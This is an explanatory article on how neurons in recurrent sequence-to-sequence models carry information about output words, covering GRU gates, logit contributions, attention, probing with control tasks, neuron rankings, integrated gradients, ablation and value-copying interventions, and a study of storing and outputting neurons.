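# How Neurons in Recurrent Sequence-to-Sequence Models Carry Information about Output Words

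## How does a recurrent encoder-decoder turn its internal state into words?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one sequence and produces another. For example, it might take in an English sentence and produce its French translation, or take in a line of a song and produce the line that follows. A recurrent model of this kind processes both sequences one item at a time. It carries a fixed-length list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next, and each number in the list counts as one neuron. The model uses these numbers to pick its output words, so they must somehow contain information that identifies a coming word, and a small body of research has tried to establish which neurons carry it.

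Two papers from 2014 gave the design its standard form. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used it to score pairs of English and French phrases inside an older, statistical translation system. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used it to translate whole sentences. Five of their networks combined scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a statistical system on the same test. Transformers later replaced recurrent networks in most language work. Interest in recurrent networks has partly revived with structured state-space models, a newer family built on recurrent connections. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences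 using Non-Linear Representations*, give this revival as a reason for studying how a recurrent state stores a sequence.

### Reading one sentence and writing another

The model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word; in the 2014 papers it was a whole word. Sutskever and colleagues used 160,000 English words and 80,000 French words, and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" token. The model has a learned vector for each token, called the token's embedding, which the network takes as input.

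The encoder network reads the input, typically starting from a state of zeros. At each step it combines the embedding of the next token with the old state to produce a new state. After the last token, which is t=0 by convention, the state is a summary of the whole sentence. In the network of Sutskever and colleagues, this summary was 8,000 numbers, whatever the length of the sentence.

A second recurrent network, the decoder, generates the output from the summary. At step 1, it combines the summary with the embedding of a start marker to produce a new state, h_1. An output layer converts h_1 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and in the simplest version the model outputs the token with the highest score. At step 2, the decoder combines h_1 with the embedding of that token. The loop continues until the model outputs a special end-of-sequence token.

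The decoder uses the same weights at every step. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) conclude from this, in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, that if the model produces one word at step 2 and a different one at step 5, the difference has to come from the hidden state. The token fed back also differs, but it identifies only the word just written. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct output sequence more probable, and any specialisation among the neurons is a by-product of that.

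### How gates keep or replace a neuron's value

The older type of recurrent network computed its entire state afresh at every step, which made it hard to hold on to anything for long. Cho and colleagues introduced a unit that can leave a value alone, now known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU. Its equations are:

```
z_t  = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t-1) + b_z)             update gate
r_t  = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t-1) + b_r)             reset gate
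h~_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t * h_(t-1)) + b_h)  proposed new values
h_t  = z_t * h_(t-1) + (1 - z_t) * h~_t           new state
```

Here x_t is the embedding of the current input token and h_(t-1) is the old state. Each W and U is a matrix of learned weights, each b is a set of learned constants, and the asterisk means that two vectors are multiplied neuron by neuron. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, so the neurons of a GRU also stay between −1 and 1.

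The update gate z has one value for each neuron, which sets how much of the neuron's old value is kept at each step. If a neuron's value is 0.8 and the proposed new value is −0.5, the neuron moves to 0.67 when z is 0.9 and to −0.37 when z is 0.1. Small differences in z add up over a sentence. After ten steps, about 90 per cent of the original value remains if z is 0.99, but only about 35 per cent if z is 0.9. A neuron can therefore preserve a value through a long output only if its gate stays very close to 1 or the rest of the network keeps supplying the same value.

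The reset gate r affects the proposal by scaling each neuron's old value before the matrix U_h mixes the old values together. When r is near 0 for a neuron, that neuron's old value contributes almost nothing to the new value proposed for any neuron. The neuron may still keep its old value, because that depends on z. A GRU can therefore store a value and separately control whether it reaches other neurons through the proposal.

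Papers define the gates differently in two ways. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe a variant that applies the reset gate after the mixing, so r sets how much one neuron's proposal depends on the old state as a whole. Both versions performed equally well in their preliminary tests, but anyone who inspects individual reset gates has to know which version the network uses. The update gate causes more confusion because papers give z opposite meanings. Cho and colleagues and Lee and colleagues write it as above, while Chung and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues swap the two terms, so that in their papers a z near 1 means overwriting. From here on, z near 1 always means that the neuron keeps its value.

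Sutskever and colleagues used an older gated unit, the long short-term memory (LSTM). Unlike the GRU, it has a memory cell separate from the hidden state, and a gate sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state at each step. An LSTM can therefore store a word in its cell, out of the output layer's reach, until the word is due. A GRU has no such gate, as Chung and colleagues point out, and exposes its whole state at every step. A stored word is then part of the state used to score the vocabulary, so the network needs another way to keep that word from being output early.

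### From neuron values to word scores

The score that the output layer gives a token is its logit. In the simplest design, each token has one learned weight for each neuron and one learned constant, its bias:

```
logit(word) = h_1 W_(word,1) + h_2 W_(word,2) + ... + h_n W_(word,n) + b_word
```

(In this formula the subscripts on h number the neurons, where earlier they numbered the steps.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The words keep the same ranking, so the word with the highest logit is also the most probable.

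The logit is a sum, so each neuron's direct contribution to a word's logit is the neuron's value times its weight for that word. For example, a state might have three neurons with the values 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, and the vocabulary might have two words. The weights for "cat" are 2, −1 and 0, the weights for "dog" are 1, −1 and 1, and the biases are zero.

| Neuron | Value | Contribution to "cat" | Contribution to "dog" | Effect on the lead of "cat" |
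|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | | 2.6 | 1.8 | +0.8 |

The model assigns "cat" a probability of 69 per cent and outputs it. Setting neuron 1 to zero, which researchers call ablation, lowers the logit of "cat" to 0.8 and that of "dog" to 0.9, so the model outputs "dog" instead.

Neuron 2 supplies almost a third of the logit of "cat", but removing it doesn't change the choice, because "dog" loses the same amount. With a larger vocabulary, the same neuron might affect the choice by raising both animals above words like "the" or "ran". A neuron's effect on the choice depends on how its contribution to one word compares with its contribution to the competing words. Each contribution depends on the weight as well as the neuron's value. A neuron at 0.9 with a weight of zero adds nothing to a word's logit, while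 one at −0.8 with a negative weight raises it.

The sum is exact for the networks of Lee and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues, which compute the logits directly from the hidden state. The translation network of Cho and colleagues has an extra layer of 500 units between the hidden state and the logits. Each unit outputs the larger of two sums, and the layer also receives the previous word and the sentence summary. The effect of one neuron therefore depends on the values of the others, so the sum is no longer exact and a researcher has to estimate the effect.

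Even where the sum is exact, it covers only the current step. A neuron with an output weight of zero for every word in the vocabulary could still determine what the model writes three steps later, because the U matrices feed its value into the gates and proposals of every neuron at the next step. Someone who examined only the output weights would miss this effect.

### Three kinds of word information in one state

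Lee and colleagues trained their network on inputs that end with a requested word and a position, and the network had to write a line with that word in that position. Suppose the input requests "moon" as the third word, and the network writes "the silver moon rises". At step 2, the decoder takes in "the", the word it just wrote, and its new state has to give "silver" the highest logit while preserving the information needed to write "moon" at step 3.

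A neuron may carry information about the word just read (input-word information), the word the model is producing now (current-output information), or a word the model will produce later (future-output information). Only current-output information has to affect the logits at the current step. In a GRU, future-output information must not favour the later word too strongly at this step, or the model would produce it too soon.

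These three cases are easy to confuse in an experiment. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier, to detect "moon" from the hidden state. The probe might succeed because the decoder will output "moon" later, is outputting it now, or has just received it back as the next input. Even if the probe scores well, the researcher can't tell which of these it detected without also controlling for the time step.

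*Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (2017) argues that the same crowding occurs in language models, where a single vector has to predict the next token, hold content for later predictions, and help look up earlier vectors. Giving each duty its own vector improved the results. *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) lists three jobs for the decoder's state in translation: keeping the sentence fluent, finding the source content for the current word, and tracking what the model has and has not yet translated.

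### Why attention matters to the search

In the plain design of Sutskever and Lee, the decoder has no access to the input after t=0. Every word still to come has to travel in the hidden state, beside whatever the state needs for the present word and whatever it retains of the last one. (Cho and colleagues relaxed this a little by giving the decoder the summary again at each step, but it is the same fixed summary every time.)

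Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this single vector was a bottleneck and added a mechanism they called attention. The encoder keeps its state for every input word. Before each output word, the model compares the decoder's current state with each stored encoder state and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. It then feeds the decoder the weighted sum of the encoder states, so the decoder receives the content for each word just before producing it.

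Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU and the one without it scored 17.82. The network without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, and *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) also reports this weakness. One test sentence defines a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the first half well but ended with a phrase about the patient's state of health. One would expect this kind of error if the state had lost information about the end of the sentence, although one example cannot prove it.

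The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network with attention also had an encoder that read the sentence in both directions. The bottleneck is also not absolute, since a fixed vector can hold a long sentence if it is large enough and the network learns to use it. Sutskever and colleagues used no attention and reported little trouble with long sentences, but their network had a much larger state and read the source sentence backwards. Reversing the source raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it placed the first source words close to the first output words.

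Attention reduces the information the decoder's state has to carry but does not eliminate it. Zheng and colleagues show a translation containing the phrase "a higher efficiency in civil service efficiency", where the decoder had evidently lost track of what it had already translated. They also started a decoder with attention from a vector of zeros instead of the sentence summary, and BLEU fell only slightly, from 35.13 to 35.01. They conclude that the decoder makes poor use of the summary. A simpler explanation is also possible. With attention, the decoder can fetch the same content from the encoder at any step, so its state has little need to carry it. A result in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2021) is consistent with this explanation. In a word-by-word translation task, the states held material from several steps only when the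 network had no attention.

The plain network is therefore the better place to look for the neurons behind a word. When a decoder with attention shows no trace of a word due in five steps, the word may still be in the encoder's states. But if a plain decoder reliably writes a requested word on time, its hidden state must have carried that word all along. The equations don't determine whether the information is in a few neurons or spread across all of them.

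## How can one find the neurons that carry a word?

A researcher can record every neuron in the hidden state at every step, but the state holds hundreds of values that change together, and most of them will differ a little between a line that contains "moon" and a line that doesn't. Some methods search the recordings for neurons whose values correlate with a word. This takes little compute and produces candidates, but a neuron's value can correlate with a word without helping to produce it. To find out whether the model relies on a neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's value and see what the model writes.

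### Training a probe

Suppose a network has learned to output requested words at requested positions, and we want to find the neurons that carry "moon" one step before it is due. We run the network on many inputs, save the hidden state at that step, and label each state "yes" if the network outputs "moon" next and "no" otherwise. We then train a linear classifier on these examples. It learns one weight per neuron and predicts "yes" when the weighted sum of the neurons' activations exceeds a threshold. If it also predicts correctly on new states, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to distinguish "moon" from other words.

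That result concerns the whole state, but recursive feature elimination can narrow it to a smaller set of neurons. One trains the probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats until accuracy falls or a chosen number of neurons remains. Lee and colleagues found their candidate neurons this way.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, got a ranking from a single probe by adding two penalties to its training loss:

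```
loss = - Σ_k log P(label_k | state_k)  +  λ1 Σ_i |w_i|  +  λ2 Σ_i (w_i)²
```

The sum over k runs over the examples and grows when the probe gives the right label a low probability. The sums over i run over the neurons' weights. The λ1 penalty pushes weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses few neurons, and if two neurons carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the other. The λ2 penalty keeps correlated neurons in together by spreading weight across them, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues then sorted the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.

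The strength of the penalties affects how many neurons the probe keeps. When the probe had to name each English word's part of speech, its accuracy was 94.0 per cent without penalties, 93.4 per cent at the values Dalvi and colleagues chose, and about 48 per cent with a λ1 a thousand times larger. Between those extremes, a researcher can get a shorter or longer list of neurons from the same network, so a finding that "only 20 per cent of the neurons" carry a word depends partly on the probe's settings.

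A linear probe's weights are also hard to compare between neurons that vary by different amounts. A neuron that moves between 0.1 and 0.2 needs ten times the weight of one that moves between −0.5 and 0.5 to have the same effect on the probe's output. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) recommend rescaling every neuron to the same average and spread before training the probe. A linear probe can also miss a word that is present, since Csordás and colleagues found recurrent states that store words in a form such probes can't read.

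### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A classifier with as many weights as examples can almost always separate them, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore weak evidence. Lee and colleagues report training accuracy of over 95 per cent for their probes. Testing on new states removes this problem, but a subtler one remains.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predicted parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. As a control task, they gave every word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its accuracy on the control task.

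A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe could have memorised most of its answers, which its accuracy on the real tags alone would not reveal. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

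*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists control tasks, in which a probe predicts a random tag assigned to each word, as a standard baseline. But they are poorly suited to studying the identity of the word itself. The tag depends only on the word, so any state that identifies the word already contains what the probe needs to predict the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem. Its probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The contradiction came from the assumption that a state can't hold information about random labels.

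*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a control task is unlike language, because it must label a word such as "love" always as a noun or always as a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. This number is higher when the probe has to memorise its answers.

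For output words, a better control breaks the link between the state and the word but leaves everything else unchanged. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Because this depends partly on the state's position in the chain, the control probes learned from labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls. To apply this design to our example, one would shuffle the "moon" labels among states from the same step with the same target position. If the probe did just as well with the shuffled labels, it was probably using the timing and not the word.

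### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

The usual way to test a neuron ranking is to give a probe only the top neurons and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this accuracy depends on both how well the probe classifies and how well the method ranked the neurons. They separated the two by giving each ranking to two different probes. They tested seven rankings: one from each of three methods, the reverse of each, and a random one.

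They tested these on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, a transformer. Their "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's word vectors, which are more like a recurrent hidden state than a transformer's feed-forward neurons are. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than random. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. One of the probes was good at memorising words, which raised its accuracy whichever coordinates it received.

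One of the three rankings needs no probe. For a single word, it reduces to a difference between averages:

```
score_i = | average of h_i when the model writes "moon"
            - average of h_i when it writes another word |
```

This is fast to compute and, unlike a classifier, can't memorise anything. But it treats each neuron separately, so it misses pairs of neurons that identify "moon" only in combination.

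The simplest control for any ranking is to compare it with random sets of equal size. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, gave a probe different numbers of coordinates from BERT and measured how well it recognised parts of speech. In the table, "ridge" is a linear probe with only the squared penalty, and "lasso" is one with only the absolute penalty.

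| How the coordinates were chosen | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ridge ranking | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Top of the lasso ranking | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| At random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

With 100 coordinates, the ranked set scores 0.96 and a random set scores 0.92, so the ranking adds only 4 points. The rest of the score comes from information spread widely over the vector or from the probe's own learning. The advantage over random sets is clearest when the sets are small.

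Fan and colleagues propose judging a method by how far its top neurons overlap with those of other methods. They measure overlap as the number of neurons that both methods chose divided by the number that either chose. The best method had an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random choices. Agreement is some evidence that a neuron carries the word, since a neuron that only one method picks may be an accident of that method. But three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, so they are hardly independent. None of the six methods tests whether the model uses the neurons.

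A related problem is naming the word that a given neuron carries. Suppose that 100 states in a sample of 100,000 precede "moon", and that a neuron is active in all 100 but also in 1 per cent of the others. Its recall, the share of "moon" states in which it is active, is 100 per cent, yet 999 of the 1,099 states that activate it do not precede "moon". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked 18 such measures by adding or removing labels and found that recall and AUC, another popular measure, fail, while correlation and F1, which also penalise false alarms, pass. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) deals with unstable labels by giving each neuron a set of possible concepts instead of a single name, with a statistical guarantee that the set includes the right one.

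### Variance explained and agreement between networks

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used a statistic that works on one neuron at a time, without a probe. It is the share of the neuron's variation that disappears once the word is known:

```
share explained = 1 - (average variance within each word) / (total variance)
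```

If a neuron takes the values 0.7 and 0.9 before "moon" and −0.7 and −0.9 before "river", its total variance is 0.65 but its variance within each word is 0.01, so the word explains about 98 per cent of the variance. Bau and colleagues applied this measure to encoder neurons and the word just read. To apply it to output words, one would group the decoder's states by the next word it writes.

A high share means that the word nearly determines the neuron's value, but the value may not identify the word. A neuron that is always 0.5 before nouns and −0.5 before everything else scores 100 per cent, even though its value is the same for "moon" and "river". Shares for different properties can also overlap. In one reported neuron, position explained 77 per cent of the variance and the word 48 per cent, which is possible because some words are more common at certain positions. Rare words inflate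 the share, since a word that occurs only once has no variance of its own. Shuffling the word labels and recomputing the share shows how large this inflation is.

Bau and colleagues also looked for neurons without naming any property in advance. They trained several translation networks separately and ran them on the same text, on the assumption that anything useful for translation would emerge more than once. For neuron i of network m, they computed:

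```
MaxCorr(i, m) = max over all j and all m' ≠ m of  | ρ( x_i^m , x_j^m' ) |
```

Here x_i^m is the list of values that neuron i of network m takes over the text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The score is the strongest correlation between this neuron and any neuron of any other network. The absolute value matters because the sign of a recurrent neuron is arbitrary: flipping it, along with all the weights into and out of the neuron, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks may therefore develop the same neuron with opposite signs. (Dalvi and colleagues print a version of the formula without the absolute value, which would overlook such a pair.)

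A neuron with a high score probably does something that translation requires, but the score doesn't show what. The neuron might track a word, a position, or the end of the sentence, so a researcher still needs the variance measure or a probe to interpret it. The method also misses information that is in a single neuron in one network but spread over ten in another. Bau and colleagues covered this case with a second ranking, based on how well all the neurons of another network together predict each neuron.

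### Crediting each neuron with a share of the output

All of these measures can pick out information that the model never uses. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes a translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which a probe recovered the correct tense from the encoder about 90 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent of the translations had the correct tense. Similarly, Antverg and Belinkov compared methods of ranking coordinates and found that the one that gave the best small sets for probing was among the weaker ones at picking coordinates that changed BERT's output.

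Integrated gradients bring the model's own output into the calculation. Lee and colleagues took the method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who published it in 2017, and used it to discard candidates with little influence on the requested word. Choose an output F, such as the probability of "moon" at step T, and a baseline state h' to compare with the actual state h. The score of neuron i is then:

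```
score_i = (h_i - h'_i) × ∫ from α=0 to 1 of  ∂F( h' + α(h - h') ) / ∂h_i  dα
```

The state h' + α(h − h') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual state as α goes from 0 to 1. At each point, the gradient ∂F/∂h_i measures how sensitive F is to a small change in neuron i. The integral averages these gradients, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the neuron's total change from the baseline. The neurons' scores add up to F(h) − F(h').

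For the logit of a word at the current step, the whole calculation reduces to one multiplication. Because the logit is a weighted sum of the neurons, its gradient with respect to h_i is W_(word,i) everywhere on the path. The integral of a constant from 0 to 1 is that constant. With a baseline of zero:

```
score_i = (h_i - 0) × W_(word,i) = h_i W_(word,i)
```

If F is the logit of "cat", these scores are the contributions listed in the table for "cat" and "dog". If F is instead the probability of "cat", the three neurons score about 0.21, 0 and −0.02. They add up to 0.19, the rise from 50 per cent at the zero state to 69 per cent at the actual state. The second neuron scores zero because it raises both words' logits equally. Lee and colleagues used the probability, which is better for finding neurons that favour one word over its competitors.

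A neuron's integrated gradients score depends on the baseline. If a neuron stays at 0.9 for every word and has a weight of 2, a zero baseline gives it a score of 1.8, although its value carries no information about which word is coming. If the baseline is the neuron's average value, the score is 0. The scores also apply only to the chosen output. As Sajjad and colleagues point out, a high score shows that a neuron is important for a prediction, but not what the neuron represents. A neuron might get a high score for "moon" at step T because it counts steps, and a researcher would have to compare scores across words and positions to find out.

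### Removing a neuron's contribution

Ablation tests a neuron directly. The researcher sets the neuron's value to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model still outputs the word. Zeroing a neuron at the current step lowers the word's logit by exactly the neuron's integrated-gradients score with a zero baseline. If the neuron is zeroed at an earlier step, the drop and the score can differ because the change passes through the gates.

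Setting a neuron to its average value removes only the part of its contribution that varies with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads in transformers, while setting it to zero also removes what it contributes to every word alike. Averaging is therefore better suited to finding the neurons that carry a particular word. However, the average has to be taken over comparable states. If a neuron counts steps, replacing its value at step 2 with an average over all steps would disturb the timing as well as the word.

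In a recurrent network, the effect of an ablation also depends on when it happens. The neuron stays at zero only while its update gate stays near 1. Otherwise the network soon overwrites the zero, and a single ablation may seem harmless even though the neuron is important later.

The usual objection to ablation is that the altered state may be unlike any that occurred in training, so the model may fail because of the disturbance rather than because information is missing. If a GRU neuron is always close to −1 or +1 and its average is near zero, both zero ablation and mean ablation give it a value it never normally takes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a more specific danger called "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives the rest of the network false information. For instance, zero might be the value the neuron normally has when the coming word is "river".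 To address this, the paper searches for the constant that harms the model least. Any further damage from another replacement value must then come from spoofing.

Recent studies mostly respond by repeating their experiments with more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zeros, averages, and values from contrasting inputs. With all three, removing the neurons linked to one kind of task hurt that task more than removing the neurons linked to another kind did. *Beyond Importance* (2026) gets the same top-ranked component with averages as with zeros.

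Averages are not always safer replacement values than zeros. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), averages gave more variable results, and the study used zeros from then on. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the replacement value can even change which attribution method performs best in tests that delete inputs in order of importance. Findings that hold for only one replacement value therefore deserve little confidence.

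It also helps to ablate random sets of neurons of the same size. If removing 100 random neurons does as much harm as removing the 100 candidates, the harm is little evidence that the candidates carry "moon". The kind of error also matters. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of BERT's 768 coordinates in an early layer without changing its predictions. At 600 to 700 coordinates, BERT made many errors, but most were nonsensical punctuation, which suggests general damage to the state more than the loss of one property. A convincing ablation would make the model write a different word in place of "moon" and leave the rest of the line intact.

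### When neurons cover for each other

Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose "moon" leads its nearest competitor by 0.8 and two neurons each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing either one reduces the lead to 0.2, and the model still writes "moon". Removing both puts "moon" 0.4 behind, and the model writes the competitor. Someone who removed one neuron at a time and looked only at the output word would conclude that neither was involved.

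Measuring the logits would expose both neurons in this example, because each removal lowers the lead by 0.6, but it would miss a backup neuron that contributes nothing until another fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies such backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a transformer, in a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were also missing gave 0.94 to 0.97, and this held for four different replacement values.

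A state of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples, so no one can test every combination. Sajjad and colleagues note that the shortcuts, such as grouping similar neurons before removing them, may overlook the right set. The reverse test, keeping the candidates and ablating everything else, is more practical. If the model still writes "moon", the candidates are enough by themselves, whether or not other neurons also carry the word. One can also delete the candidates from the recordings and train a new probe on the remaining neurons. If the new probe succeeds, those neurons also contain the information, or at least something closely related to it.

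### Overwriting a neuron with a value from elsewhere

A stronger test replaces the candidate neurons' values with ones that should produce a specific result. For example, one run could request "moon" as word 5 and another "river" as word 5. At step 3, the experimenter copies the candidate neurons' values from the "moon" run into the "river" run, which then continues. If the model now writes "moon" as word 5, the copied values were enough to change the word. Both requests should use the same position, because otherwise the copy might transfer the timing too. Values can also come from another step of the same run. Lee and colleagues reset some neurons to their values from one step earlier to see whether the requested word would arrive one step late.

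Copying the entire state would always work, since the second run would continue from the same state as the first. Success is therefore stronger evidence when the set is small, and a researcher should compare the set with random ones of the same size. A researcher can also copy all the other neurons instead. If copying only the candidates produces "moon" and copying only the remaining neurons does too, the information is redundant.

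Antverg and Belinkov used a related technique that shifts each coordinate towards its average for the desired property. When they shifted 50 coordinates to change the gender of Spanish words, 49 per cent of BERT's predictions changed, and 37 per cent of all predictions became the same word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates changed only 1 per cent of predictions, so a neuron that appears irrelevant under ablation can still control the output. However, they moved the highest-ranked coordinate by eight times the difference between the averages. In a GRU, a shift of that size could easily take a neuron outside its range of −1 to 1.

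Even values copied from real states can form an unrealistic combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose a network's normal states for two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape of normal states except a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes, which contains every combination of the neurons' normal values.

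Grant and colleagues do not conclude that overwriting is invalid. An abnormal change doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses and that pathway happens to produce the expected word. Their examples of such pathways come from small artificial networks, so it is unclear how often these pathways affect real experiments.

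Researchers can at least measure how unusual an altered state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a bell-shaped distribution to unaltered activations and flags altered ones more than 2 units from the average, using a distance that accounts for how neurons vary together. That threshold would be too strict for a large hidden state, because a typical unaltered state of 500 normally distributed neurons lies about 22 units from the average. Grant and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the distance between altered and unaltered states with the distance between two sets of unaltered states.

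## Which neurons hold a word until it is due, and which produce it?

The most direct evidence comes from one experiment, which Lee and colleagues, four researchers at National Taiwan University, posted as a preprint in March 2023. They trained a GRU encoder-decoder without attention to write a requested word at a requested position, and then looked for the neurons responsible. Two of the groups they describe concern the word itself. Storing neurons hold its identity while the network writes other words, and outputting neurons give it the highest logit when it is due. (Two further groups, counting and triggering neurons, control the timing.)

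The evidence for the storing neurons is fairly good, although it lacks an important control. The figures for the outputting neurons are more striking but are much weaker evidence, because the way Lee and colleagues chose these neurons almost guarantees the result.

### A word and a position at the end of the line

The network was trained on pairs of consecutive lines from the Gutenberg collection of books and from song lyrics on the website Lyrics Freak, with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. It read the first line and had to write the second. For each pair, Lee and colleagues picked a random token from the second line and added it, followed by its position, to the end of the first. If the lines were "the night is calm" and "the silver moon rises", the input might be "the night is calm moon 3". Nothing separates the line from the request, so the network had to learn from examples to treat the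 last two tokens differently.

The training loss covered every word of the second line and gave the requested word no extra weight. Training still favours a network that uses the request, because it can then predict "moon" almost with certainty instead of relying only on the first line and the words written so far.

The trained network put the requested word in the right place in 98.5 per cent of cases on one dataset and 98.1 per cent on the other. An LSTM version averaged 97.5 per cent, and a network that received several requests at once reached 95.2 per cent.

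The decoder has no further access to the input, but at each step it receives the token it has just written, which could in principle help it keep track of the request. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing all of these tokens with random ones. Accuracy was still 98.0 per cent, so the hidden state contained almost everything the decoder needed to place the word.

The experiment shows only how a recurrent state can hold a word that is already fixed. The encoder reads "moon" at t=−1 and the position at t=0, and after that the network just has to preserve the word and output it on time. A translation network, by contrast, has to work out which word to write, and its state may not clearly favour one word until the step at which it writes that word. The decoder did choose the other words in each line, but the analysis of storage covers only the requested ones.

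Lee and colleagues also analysed only the 50 most common tokens, which account for 48 per cent of the data, and positions 1 to 13, which account for 75 per cent. These tokens include "i", but a word like "moon" may well have been too rare. The network saw these 50 tokens far more often in training than most of the other 19,950, so the same figures may not apply to rare words.

### From candidates to tested neurons

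The search had three stages, which Lee and colleagues present as a general method for recurrent networks. In the first, they trained a probe, a linear support vector machine, to recognise states from runs that produce "moon". If its accuracy was above 95 per cent, they considered it plausible that some neurons store "moon" and used recursive feature elimination to pick out candidates. They recommend selecting leniently at this stage, because the later stages can remove false candidates but can't restore neurons that the classifier missed.

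The 95 per cent threshold is less demanding than it sounds. It is a training accuracy, and how hard it is to reach depends on how many of the examples were positive, that is, from runs that produce the word. The fifty tokens make up 48 per cent of the data, so they average just under 1 per cent each. If the classifier for an average token were given positives and negatives in their natural proportions, it could reach about 99 per cent accuracy by always predicting "no". Lee and colleagues may have balanced the two groups, but the main text doesn't give the proportions. Passing the threshold is therefore weak evidence for storing neurons, and the case for such neurons depends on the two later stages.

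In the filtering stage, Lee and colleagues used integrated gradients to discard candidate neurons with little influence on the probability of "moon" at step T. For a state from an earlier step, the integrated-gradients score includes the neuron's influence through the gates and proposals of every step in between. The main text doesn't give the cut-off, and a stricter one would have produced smaller groups, so the percentages are better read as rough group sizes than as measurements of how many neurons a word needs.

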